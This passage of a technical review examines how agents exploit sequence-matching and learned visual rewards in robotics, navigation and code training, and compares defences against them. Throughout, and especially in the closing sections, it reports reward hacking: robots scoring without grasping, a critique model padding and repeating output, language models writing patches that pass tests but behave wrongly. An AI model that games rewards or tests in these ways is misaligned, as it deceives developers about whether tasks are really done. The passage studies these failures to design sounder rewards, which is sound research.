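| ORCA, no pretraining | skipping a step that looks minor | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
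| ORCA, pretrained | the same | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |

Huey and colleagues also tested RoboCLIP, an earlier method that encodes the whole video at once and gives one reward at the end of the episode. It failed on every sped-up task and averaged 0.05 at normal speed. So comparing whole sequences is not enough by itself, although RoboCLIP differs from ORCA in many other ways.

The arm's average of 0.50 came from uneven results across tasks. With pretraining, pushing with the stick, opening a door, closing a door and opening a window accounted for about three quarters of the total. The arm scored 0.04 or less on inserting a block, pushing a cylinder and basketball.

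The nearly equal averages with and without pretraining also hide two large, opposite changes. Pretraining raised the return by 0.79 on the stick task but lowered it by 0.71 on door opening, from 1.60 to 0.89. TemporalOT had barely learned to open the door from the sped-up demonstration, so the half of training spent on TemporalOT was largely wasted, while the agent without pretraining had twice as long to learn from ORCA.

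ORCA's lead is much less certain at normal speed. Without pretraining, it averaged 0.33, well below plain OT's 0.47. With pretraining, it averaged 0.57, with standard errors of 0.04 for ORCA and 0.03 for OT. This is probably a real improvement over OT, but OT wasn't pretrained on another reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ordered coverage. More than half of the gain from pretraining also came from door opening, which rose from 0 to 1.45.

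Oddly, ORCA without pretraining did better on the sped-up demonstrations than on the originals. On door opening, it scored 1.60 with the sped-up video and 0 with the normal one. One possible reason is that ORCA multiplies together an occupancy score for each frame, and the sped-up videos have only about a third as many frames. If an agent's score averages 0.95 per frame, the product is about 0.21 over 30 frames and 0.006 over 100. A long demonstration may therefore give an untrained agent almost no reward to learn from. But returns were lower with the sped-up video on half of the ten tasks, so length can't be the whole explanation.

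### Results on the humanoid

The humanoid demonstrations have only ten frames, and ORCA did well on them without pretraining, averaging about 63 successful steps out of 120. Pretraining with TemporalOT lowered the average to 43.3, because TemporalOT almost always failed and left ORCA with half the training time. Pretraining did help with raising the left arm (from 66 to 82 steps) and lowering both arms (from 20 to 33), but it reduced successful steps for holding both arms out from 73 to 8.5.

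The paper's abstract reports a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-level matching method. That figure compares the pretrained ORCA agent with TemporalOT, which averaged 6.55. But the appendix gives 14.67 for OT, which is also a frame-level method. The improvement over OT is about threefold with pretraining and a little over fourfold without it. On the task of lowering both arms, OT managed 30 steps, close to the pretrained agent's 33 and better than the 20 steps without pretraining.

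ORCA's advantage is still large, but part of it could come from the confidence scaling, which favours positive rewards like ORCA's and Threshold's.

### Other speeds, small objects and impossible frames

Huey and colleagues also changed the speed of individual segments in demonstrations of opening a door, opening a window and pulling a lever. TemporalOT's return dropped sharply at any level of misalignment. ORCA's return stayed higher throughout, but it fell more when they slowed a demonstration down than when they sped it up.

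They give two reasons for the weaker results with slow demonstrations. TemporalOT gave the agent a poor start, and the failing agents followed the general motion of the arm but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. They suspect that the distance measure responds more to the arm than to such details, so most subgoals can reach fairly good coverage without them. The skipping condition predicts trouble in this situation. Slowing a segment also repeats its frames, so ORCA counts any mismatch there several times. That could help if the segment contains the grasp, but it could hurt if the agent merely looks a little different from the expert.

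Pushing the small cylinder, which the encoder barely detects, remained difficult for every method. At normal speed, OT scored highest, at 0.25, followed by ORCA at 0.21 without pretraining and 0.12 with it. On the sped-up demonstration, no method exceeded 0.07.

Huey and colleagues also warn that a policy will fail if the demonstration contains subgoals it can never reach, for example because of physical limits. By their formula, an unreachable frame doesn't necessarily change which behaviour is best. If no agent can get closer than 0.5 to the frame, every agent loses at least 39 per cent of its reward. But the losses multiply, so ten such frames would leave less than 1 per cent of the reward. The humanoid also earns a reward for staying upright, so the matching reward could then become too small to affect its behaviour. Huey and colleagues hope that ORCA can eventually help to identify which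 subgoals are realistic.

### An outside test

Huey and colleagues report in their conference slides that ORCA also beats the baselines when it has several demonstrations, at the same or different speeds. *TimeRewarder* tested ORCA in a harder version of this setting, using the paper's usual set-up of 100 expert videos, a success reward and varied starting positions, where even a successful agent would not look exactly like any one demonstration.

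*TimeRewarder* reports that TemporalOT had almost no success in these conditions. ORCA could outperform Liu and colleagues' automatic discount scheduling, but its results varied strongly between tasks. *TimeRewarder*'s learned progress reward was more stable. The comparison is independent of ORCA's designers, but it is not neutral because *TimeRewarder* proposes a competing method.

It attributes the uneven results to two features of ORCA. One is that multiplying the scores penalises long demonstrations, which fits the difference between short and long videos in Huey and colleagues' own tests. With varied starting positions, no frame is likely to match exactly, so the product would shrink even faster.

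ORCA does penalise skipped frames, so the other criticism, that it allows an agent to skip them "without penalty", is too strong. A skipped frame lowers the reward for the rest of the episode, and in the ring the agent that skips earns only 14 per cent of the full reward in room 3. But the penalty is only as large as the visual difference, so skipping a step that barely changes the encoder's output is hardly penalised.

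## How can the similarity measure itself be fooled?

Alignment rules rely on the encoder's distances, so if the encoder gives a wrong state almost the same embedding as a right one, optimal transport (OT), dynamic time warping (DTW) and ordered coverage all count the wrong state as a match. Some of these errors occur in scenes unlike the encoder's training data, and others in familiar scenes where a small detail, such as whether the gripper is holding anything, barely affects the embedding. Several recent methods try to withhold reward in such cases.

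### Why training finds the errors

Suppose someone hangs photographs of rooms 1, 2 and 3 in room 0 of the four-room example, and the encoder encodes a photograph of a room the same way as the room itself. An agent that stays in room 0, looks at the photographs in order and then keeps looking at the last one produces the same distance matrix as the finisher. Every reward computed from that matrix therefore gives both agents the same return.

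Even if each photograph is 0.05 away from the real room, ORCA gives the agent 86 per cent of the full reward once it reaches the third photograph. In the earlier version of the ring where each middle room takes 20 steps, this agent earns about 59 over 125 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, while the agent that does the task earns 44.

Random errors can cause the same problem, because training favours whichever states score well. Suppose many wrong states are truly 0.5 away from the target frame, while a correctly performed step usually has a measured distance of 0.2. Suppose also that the encoder's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, are independent across states, and are the same each time a state is measured. If the agent tries 10 wrong states, the lowest measured distance among them will be about 0.35 on average. If it tries 1,000, the lowest will be about 0.18, which scores better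 than the correct step. An encoder that is accurate on typical images can therefore still fail as a reward, and a longer search makes failure more likely.

Training also takes the agent to unusual images. A demonstration shows only competent behaviour, while an untrained robot flails, drops things and falls over.

### The falling humanoid

Huey and colleagues ran into this problem with their simulated humanoid. Standard pretrained encoders gave such noisy rewards that training failed with every matching method. So they trained a network to predict the positions of the humanoid's 18 joints from an image, and defined the distance between two images as the distance between their predicted joint positions. The training set contained 9,038 images from successful and unsuccessful attempts at various poses, including splits.

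The new distances were smoother, but the network made errors on unfamiliar poses. In one illustrated trajectory, the humanoid falls but the network predicts that it is still upright, so the reward for resembling the final frame of a left-arm task is high during the fall.

To correct this, Huey and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Theirs compresses each image's embedding from 2,048 numbers to 32. Let L be the reconstruction error for the current image, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of that error on the training images. The confidence score is

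c = 1 if L < μ, and otherwise c = exp(−(L − μ)² / (2(kσ)²))

with k = 2. An image two standard deviations above the mean keeps 61 per cent of its matching reward, one at four keeps 14 per cent, and one at six keeps about 1 per cent. The total reward is c times the matching reward, plus a weighted reward for keeping the torso high without using too much effort.

In the illustrated fall, the scaled reward follows the true reward much more closely than the unscaled one does. Huey and colleagues also observed that unfamiliar images from partly trained agents tended to have larger and more varied reconstruction errors. This makes the correction plausible, but a corrected reward curve for one fall does not show how much the scaling helps an agent learn. It also doesn't show that an agent would learn to fall without the scaling, because the separate reward for staying upright already discourages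 falling.

A high reconstruction error suggests that an image is unfamiliar, but a low one does not guarantee that the distance is right. An image of a gripper beside a stick may be familiar, and then the confidence score stays near 1 even if the encoder fails to capture the gap between them. Scaling also has the wrong effect on negative rewards, as explained earlier.

### Small objects and missed contact

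ResNet50, the robot arm's encoder, was trained to recognise objects, a task that rarely depends on whether a finger touches a handle. At the usual image size, its last stage averages features over a grid of 49 cells. An object that affects only one cell contributes about 2 per cent of the average, while the robot's arm may cover many cells. Neighbouring cells also pick up some information about the object, but the arm still tends to dominate the average. This fits the earlier failures with the small cylinder and with lining up the gripper.

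Verghese and Atkeson (2026) describe examples on a real robot in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*. One of their rewards used VIP, an encoder trained on human videos, to measure the distance between the current image and a goal image. When the robot missed a microwave's handle but pulled its arm back anyway, it still received some reward. In one run of a cloth-folding task, the robot learned to move its gripper to the final position and stop there, without picking up the corner of the cloth.

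Their alternative measures what happens to the object. A network trained on human videos of the task predicts how points on the object will move before the next frame. The reward adds up the agreement between the predicted and observed movements:

r = Σ max(cos(predicted movement, observed movement), 0)

The cosine is 1 if a point moves in the predicted direction and negative if it moves the opposite way. The failed microwave attempt gets no reward because the door never moves.

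For each task, the robot started from a policy trained on 10 demonstrations and then practised for 100 episodes. The table gives success rates, and the rates after practice are averages over three runs.

| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with object motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

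Practising with VIP made the robot worse at all three tasks, the kind of decline that Laidlaw and colleagues' narrower definition of reward hacking requires. But the robot practised for only 100 episodes, and the microwave runs with VIP varied widely, so unstable learning may explain part of the decline. In a simulated cabinet task with 300,000 training steps, VIP did about as well as the object-motion reward.

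The object-motion formula can also be exploited because it never penalises movement in the wrong direction. A robot could swing the microwave door back and forth, earning reward on each outward swing and losing nothing on the return, like the bicycle that rode in circles. The robots in these tests were unlikely to discover this because they learned only limited corrections to a policy that already worked some of the time.

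### Asking a model whether the task is done

A vision-language model (VLM) can classify an attempt as successful or unsuccessful without comparing frames. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) gave a VLM a video of each episode and a short task description. The robot received a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if the VLM classified the attempt as successful.

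In a simulated task in which the robot has to fit a nut onto a peg, the model often classified attempts as successes when the robot had only picked up the nut. During training, the reward rose but true successes stayed at zero. Gumbsch and colleagues describe this as severe reward hacking caused by false positives, which are failures that the model classifies as successes.

Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the description before training begins. It uses 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. The method makes a clip from the start of each demonstration to every later frame, so many clips show an unfinished task. A second VLM looks at the first one's mistakes and suggests a new description. The method keeps the suggestion if it improves the score

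share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

When the task was to pick up a can and place it in a container, the original description accepted every finished clip but also 26.1 per cent of the unfinished ones. The new description accepted 68.8 per cent of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones.

Missing some successes to reduce false positives can be worthwhile because false positives are not random. If the model always mistakes a lifted can for success, an agent can lift the can in every episode and always earn the reward. Missed successes slow learning, but success still earns more than failure.

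However, a useless description can outscore a useful one. A description that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00, while one that accepts every success but also 2 per cent of unfinished clips scores only 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovered once it reached a description that rejects everything. They therefore repeat the search from different starting points and with different VLMs, and each run takes 1.5 to 4 hours.

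The figures for the can task come from the three demonstrations used in the search, none of which shows a failed attempt. Tests with learning robots are more informative. On four Meta-world tasks, the new descriptions raised success rates by up to 40 per cent over the original ones. For a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the new description raised the success rate by about 20 per cent, and the robot did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success test. This was the only real-world task, and it had three training runs.

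### Teaching the reward model about failure

Successful videos give a reward model little information about failure. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues) creates artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards, so that a robot that has just grasped a cup appears to drop it. If it cuts a six-frame video after frame 4 and adds frames 3 and 2, the correct progress values are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6, 3/6 and 2/6. *TimeRewarder*'s reversed pairs of frames serve a similar purpose.

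Zhang and colleagues tested whether the rewards ranked recorded failures, near successes and successes in the correct order on 17 tasks the model had not trained on. The rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and fell to 0.56 without rewinding. RoboCLIP, the older whole-video method, scored 0.00.

Another comparison shows why testing only on successful videos can mislead. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each frame's position in the video, the correlation for its progress estimates on new successful videos rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but the correlation for ranking successes and failures fell from 0.82 to 0.71. They attribute this to overfitting, since a model given the frame number can predict rising progress whatever the robot does.

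Rewinding changes the order of the frames but adds no new images, so a rewound success never shows an arm pushing the bottle without the stick. The better ranking of real failures suggests that the method helps beyond literal reversals, but that comparison used recorded attempts and doesn't show how much rewinding helps when a robot is seeking high rewards. With the complete method, a real two-armed robot's average success rate over five tasks rose from 12 to 68 per cent after about an hour of practice. However, a person also marked each success so that the robot received a bonus, which would have limited the effect of errors in the learned reward.

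*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues) corrects the reward model while the agent is learning. Its network compares the current image with the first image and the goal to estimate the fraction of the task completed. The reward is this estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty. The network learns the correct fraction on expert videos, while on the agent's images it learns to output 0.9 times its own current estimate.

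On its own, this correction would reduce an estimate to about 35 per cent of its original value after ten full rounds, but the expert videos counteract it. In a simplified case with squared errors and equal weights, an image that appears in both sets settles at 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent, of the correct value. A state that scores well only because of an error should therefore lose most of its reward as the agent keeps visiting it, while states that resemble the expert's should lose little.

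Ayalew and colleagues trained agents on six Meta-world tasks with 100 expert videos per task. The correction improved performance on various tasks, particularly opening a door and using a hammer. On a simple reaching task, though, returns declined later in training, and they declined less without the correction. They suspect that the method penalised the agent too much when it was already behaving like the expert. The correction treats all of the agent's images as inferior, including those from successful attempts.

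*PROGRESSOR* also tested a frozen version of its reward model on recorded real-robot data. Half of the demonstrations failed, for example by missing a drawer handle by a few centimetres. The reward determined how strongly a new policy copied each recorded action, and policies trained with *PROGRESSOR* had a higher average success rate than those trained with three other visual reward models. This test did not use the online correction, and no agent was searching for ways to exploit the reward.

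### Rewarding only confident progress

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses states that look nearly complete but are physically wrong. The Reference-Anchored Reward Model needs only one demonstration per task, although its network first learns to compare clips from ordinary videos. It compares the agent's last few frames with every five-frame clip of the demonstration and uses the position of the best match as the progress estimate. The agent earns 1 if the match is strong enough and further along than any earlier accepted match in the episode, and 0 otherwise. The model sets the required strength at each point based on how well the demonstration matches itself.

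An agent can therefore collect each stage only once, and waiting at a false match earns nothing more. In a one-frame version of this rule in the ring, the finisher earns 3 and the skipper earns 1, because jumping straight to room 3 counts as one advance. But the rule also favours slow progress, since an agent that moves through two clips at a time earns half as many rewards. The progress estimate also can't go down again after a false match near the end, so the agent earns nothing for properly completing the steps in between.

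Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth. The failed attempt earned 0.50 times as much as the successful one with the confidence test, and about 1.89 times as much without it. A failed attempt can earn more because the rule counts how many times the estimate reaches a new high, however small the increase. Four other models, scored with the same counting rule on the same single pair of attempts, gave ratios between 0.82 and 0.97.

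Yang and colleagues trained agents on nine simulated tasks, with five runs per task, and report the best overall success rates for their method. These agents also received a signal when they completed the task. In a further experiment on two tasks, removing the confidence test lowered success, and so did making it too strict, because a strict test rejected useful progress. On a real robot with 30 practice attempts, the method picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 trials, compared with 9 for a reward given only on success.

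### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Failure or task in the test | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scaling, Huey and colleagues | One falling humanoid | Reduces positive rewards for useful new poses as well as bad ones |
| Confidence test, Yang and colleagues | One failed cloth fold, plus training on nine simulated tasks | Can reject real progress if too strict |
| Online correction, Ayalew and colleagues | Training on six simulated tasks | Needs many expert videos and may penalise competent behaviour |
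| Rewound videos, Zhang and colleagues | Recorded failures and near successes | Adds no images of unfamiliar failures |
| Revised description, Gumbsch and colleagues | Success reported too early | Needs labelled demonstrations and may miss real successes |
| Object motion, Verghese and Atkeson | A missed handle and a skipped grasp | Needs a separate model for each task and reliable object tracking |

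The tests use different robots and failures, so they don't show which defence is strongest, but they do suggest that the right choice depends on the cause of the error. Confidence scaling suits a falling humanoid because the image is unfamiliar, but it may not help when a robot misses a handle in an ordinary-looking scene. Measuring the object's motion addresses the missed handle directly, if the tracker can follow the object.

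Online correction could in principle reduce both kinds of error, because it lowers the reward for whatever the agent does. But if the network can't distinguish a grasp from a near miss, the correction can't lower the score for one without lowering it for the other, and training on expert videos keeps both scores high.

Combining defences may therefore work better than making any one of them stricter. Verghese and Atkeson suggest using their step-by-step reward together with a model that judges success at the end of the episode. An agent would then have to move the object convincingly and leave a convincing final scene. This would prevent more exploits only if the two models make different mistakes.

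## Do the same exploits arise when the demonstration is a route or a text?

Designers also build sequence-matching rewards from routes through buildings and from written solutions to problems. Waiting and looping rarely increase the reward in these settings, but an agent can still score well while missing a short, vital part of the task. Both settings also often have a separate test of whether the agent succeeded, which a lone video lacks. Giving the reward only when the agent succeeds removes some exploits, but the agent can still take a shortcut to the goal.

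### Following directions through a building

In vision-and-language navigation, an agent reads directions and moves through a simulation made from images of real buildings. At each position it sees in every direction, then either moves to a neighbouring position or stops, which ends the episode. Each set of directions comes with a reference path as the demonstration. The designer measures distances on the building's map rather than between images, so the agent can't earn reward by exploiting an image encoder's errors.

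A common reward function gave agents credit only for getting closer to the goal and reaching it. In *Stay on the Path*, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) pointed out that on Room-to-Room, a standard benchmark, this reward also happens to favour following the directions, because every reference path is the shortest route. They joined pairs of these paths to make a second benchmark, Room-for-Room. Its reference paths average about 20 metres but connect points only about 10 metres apart, so an agent can halve its journey by ignoring the directions.

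Jain and colleagues' remedy is to reward coverage of the reference path:

PC = (1/N) · Σ_j exp(−d_j / d_th)

Here N is the number of positions on the reference path, and d_j is the distance from position j to the nearest point the agent visited. The threshold d_th, 3 metres in these buildings, is how close to the goal the agent must stop to succeed. They multiply this coverage by a length score:

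LS = E / (E + |E − L|)

L is the length of the agent's path, and E is the length expected for that much coverage, calculated as the reference length multiplied by PC. The product of PC and the length score is called coverage weighted by length score (CLS). At the end of the episode, the agent receives its CLS, plus 1 if it succeeded.

Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, objected that coverage ignores order. They proposed normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW):

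nDTW = exp(−W / (N · d_th))

where W is the usual dynamic time warping (DTW) cost. They also defined a stricter score that equals nDTW if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Navigation papers call this score SDTW, where the S stands for success. It has nothing to do with soft-DTW, although Wang and colleagues use the same letters for soft alignment in SDTW+. A recent survey, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), writes the success-weighted score as both sDTW and SDTW.

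The table shows these scores for the four-room example, with d_th set to 0.5 so that an agent succeeds only by ending in room 3.

| Trajectory | CLS | CLS, plus 1 on success | nDTW | Success-weighted DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finisher | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Late finisher | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow walker | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Staller | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Skipper | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
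| Reverser | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Circler | 0.43 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The reverser has a perfect CLS because it visits every room and walks the right distance. The ring is therefore a counterexample to Jain and colleagues' statement that only the reference path can get a perfect score if that path starts where the agent does and has no loops. The extra 1 for success puts the reverser well behind the finisher here, but it doesn't help on a round trip. If the demonstration is 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, an agent that walks the circuit backwards also ends in the right place and collects the full reward of 2, even though its nDTW is only 0.20.

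nDTW divides by N, so a long route doesn't shrink the score the way a long demonstration does under ORCA. The drawback is that each missed position matters less on a longer route. Missing one by 3 metres lowers the score by 15 per cent on a route of 6 positions and by 3 per cent on a route of 30.

### What training on these rewards changed

Ilharco and colleagues reward the agent for the change in nDTW after each move. If the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal, it also receives a final bonus that falls from 1 at the goal to 0 at 3 metres. Because each nDTW reward is the difference between successive scores, an agent can't gain reward by walking in circles when there is no discounting.

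Discounting can still favor a shortcut. In the ring, moving straight into room 3 raises nDTW by 0.23, while moving into room 1 raises it by only 0.09. An agent that finishes the route earns more in total, 1.86 against 1.23 for one that takes the shortcut and stops, but with a discount factor below about 0.78 the shortcut has the higher return.

The next table shows how trained agents performed on Room-for-Room, in buildings they had not seen before. All figures are percentages.

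| Study | Reward | Success rate | CLS | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Goal only | 28.6 | 20.4 | – |
| Jain and colleagues | Success and CLS | 26.1 | 34.6 | – |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Goal only | 28.7 | 33.4 | 26.9 |
| Ilharco and colleagues | nDTW gains and success | 28.5 | 35.4 | 30.4 |

In both studies, the agents followed the route more closely without succeeding more often. The size of the improvement is uncertain. Ilharco and colleagues wrote their own version of the agent, and with the goal-only reward it already had nearly the same CLS as the agent Jain and colleagues had trained on CLS. Much of the 14-point gain in the earlier study may therefore depend on implementation details.

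A test with shortened directions gives better evidence that the reward changed what the agents learned. When Jain and colleagues gave the agents only the last five words or punctuation marks of the directions, the other agent's CLS fell from 34.6 to 25.3, while the goal-only agent's stayed at 20.4, so the goal-only agent had hardly been using the directions. Its paths averaged 32.5 metres, longer than the reference paths, so it wasn't taking shortcuts either.

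Ilharco and colleagues also asked nine people to rank randomly generated paths by which they would want a robot to take. nDTW matched the rankings better than CLS did in 162 of the 208 comparisons that were not ties. However, no agent had searched these paths for weaknesses in the score, so the result is weak evidence about reward hacking.

Some later work still uses these rewards. *ETP-R1* (2025) fine-tunes a navigation agent on the sum of nDTW, success-weighted DTW and a path-length score, minus a penalty for the final distance to the goal. Other papers have dropped route matching. The reward in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) depends on stopping near the goal and penalises any path longer than the shortest one. *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026) uses success weighted by path length, which would give the skipper 1 and the finisher one third.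 Both of these rewards work if the directions describe the shortest route, but they discourage an agent from following a deliberate detour.

### What paying only on success can and can't fix

Multiplying the match by success gives nothing to the staller, the slow walker or the reverser, however well they match part of the route. It also weakens the incentive to skip. The skipper earns 70 per cent of the finisher's reward under Jain and colleagues' sum, but 37 per cent under success-weighted DTW. The rest of the penalty has to come from the match, because the skipper reaches the goal.

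The success test can be too crude. On a round trip, the agent starts at the goal, so it can succeed by stopping immediately. In the circular version of the ring, it would then receive Ilharco and colleagues' full bonus of 1, although it would receive 1.80 for completing the circuit. Neighbouring positions in these buildings are only about 2 metres apart, so an agent can often stop one position early and still succeed. The sliding bonus reduces the incentive to do this by giving only about a third of the full amount.

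Because this reward is given only on success, an untrained robot arm would have almost nothing to learn from. The problem is milder on Room-for-Room, where even random walks succeed about 14 per cent of the time and Jain and colleagues first trained their agents to copy the reference paths. Ilharco and colleagues' training reward avoids the problem because it rewards better matching in every episode and only its final bonus depends on success.

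The simulator records the positions of the agent and the goal. A single video provides no such signal for the agent's own attempts, only a last frame to compare them with. ORCA's factor for closeness to the last frame works like a soft version of the success condition, but it relies on the encoder and so shares the errors of the matching reward.

### Comparing code with a developer's patch

A language model that writes code can also learn from a demonstration, such as a developer's patch for a bug. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on bugs from public software projects. The model reads a bug report and the relevant files, reasons about the problem, and writes its changes. Its reward is −1 if the answer has the wrong format, and otherwise a score between 0 and 1 for how similar its patch is to the developer's. This reward requires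 no tests, which take a lot of computation to run and often need a software environment that nobody has prepared.

The score comes from a standard Python function that compares two strings:

similarity = 2M / T

T is the total number of characters in both strings, and M is the number of matching characters. To compute M, the function finds the longest stretch that the strings share, then repeats the search in the text on each side of it.

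Suppose a website should admit anyone aged 18 or over, and the developer's patch contains the line `if age >= 18:`. If a model writes `if age > 18:` instead, the site wrongly turns away 18-year-olds. The two lines have 13 and 12 characters, and 12 of them match, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The line `if 18 <= age:` is correct, but only 7 characters match in order, so its similarity is 14/26, or 0.54. Similarity and correctness rank the two answers in opposite orders, which makes them a hackable pair in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

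If each patch also includes the same 100 characters of unchanged code, both scores rise close to the maximum. The wrong patch still scores higher, at more than 0.99 compared with about 0.95 for the correct one.

Some of the robot's exploits don't work here. Swapping two equally long blocks of code with nothing in common cuts the score to about half, because the function matches characters in order. Repeating a line also lowers the score, since each character of the developer's patch can match only once. But omitting a step lowers the score only according to its share of the characters, as ORCA penalises a skipped step only by its visual difference.

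An exact copy of the developer's patch always gets the highest score, but the model doesn't see that patch and has to guess. Suppose developers fix a certain bug in two ways, equally often, and half of the text is the same in both. Writing one of the fixes earns 1 if it matches the developer's and 0.5 if it doesn't, an average of 0.75. Writing the shared half followed by both endings earns 0.8 whichever fix the developer used, even if the combined code doesn't run. The formula allows this exploit, but Wei and colleagues do not report it or any other reward hacking.

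The results suggest that similarity was a useful reward. When the models were given the files that needed changing, the one trained with this reward fixed 34.8 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that checks answers with tests. A model trained to imitate worked examples fixed 29.6 per cent. The original model fixed 5.4 per cent, but it used the right format only 12.2 per cent of the time, so formatting may explain much of its low score.

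Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. This reward led to similar formatting but worse repairs, and its average was still about zero at the end of training. Partial credit therefore gave the model something to learn from, as it does for a robot. Wei and colleagues warn that their partial-credit score measures similarity in text rather than behaviour and may discourage correct alternatives.

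*Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) compares the structure and data flow of two patches as well as their words. This should penalise harmless rewording less, but `>` and `>=` still produce almost the same structure. *PatchBench* (2026) uses a similar measure to evaluate coding agents and cautions that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a correct patch. It treats scores above 0.75 as a sign that the model has memorised the developer's answer.

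### Comparing one step at a time

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same similarity formula to single steps of an expert's solution. The model receives the problem and the expert's earlier steps, writes out its own reasoning, which is not scored, and then gives the next step.

This removes the incentive to skip ahead, because the model always starts from the point the expert had reached and can't get to a later reward sooner. But it also means that a mistake doesn't reduce later rewards during training. If the expert writes `x > 1` and the model writes `x < 1`, the model gets a reward of 0.8, and the next exercise starts from the expert's correct line.

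Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 difficult mathematics problems. The table shows its average score on four sets of test problems.

| Training reward | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.6 |
| Correct final answer | 24.5 |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity of each step | 27.6 |
| Similarity of each step, then correct final answer | 28.3 |

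Stepwise comparison did best among the single rewards, but the differences are small. Two of the test sets have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer can raise some component scores by 3.3 points. The gain also depended on leaving out exercises where all the model's attempts earned nearly the same reward. Without that filter, the stepwise method averaged 24.7, almost the same as the original model.

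Deng and colleagues then applied the method to software repair, using 5,000 recorded solutions from a stronger model. With the right files provided, their model fixed 14.8 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 8.4 per cent for a model trained by direct imitation. The two models learned from different sets of solutions, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Like Wei and colleagues, they report no reward hacking.

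### When models did exploit a written reference

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) documents a clear case in a related setting, where a model was trained to write critiques of answers and rewarded when they resembled critiques written by people. At first, the reward measured recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write far too many criticisms, which raised its reward but worsened its results on benchmarks. Recall ignores surplus criticisms just as ORCA ignores surplus frames, but a robot loses time on extra movements, while a model can easily add sentences.

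The next version also depended on how many of the model's points matched. Late in long training runs, the model began repeating the same critiques. Its answers grew very long and its reward for matching rose, while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The fix was to have the language model that judged similarity check for repetition first. The string formula would have penalised this repetition automatically, so this case doesn't show that the models of Wei and colleagues or Deng and colleagues would do the same.

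The obvious defence for code is to run it. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends rewarding program repairs for passing tests wherever possible, and using similarity for security repairs when no reliable test exists. But tests can miss errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) asked language models to write patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the true fix. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 22.4 per cent of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8 per cent. A success condition may therefore become easier to exploit as models improve.

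Matching a demonstration can also protect against a faulty success test. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) studied a coding task called countdown, in which models learned to hack a reward for success. More than 96 per cent of their answers still exploited the reward even when the models were first trained on human examples and then penalised for departing from that style. The rate fell to 1 per cent when the reward also included a classifier trained to distinguish complete human answers from the models' own. The penalty compared answers word by word, and a hacked answer can share most of its words and local patterns with an honest one.
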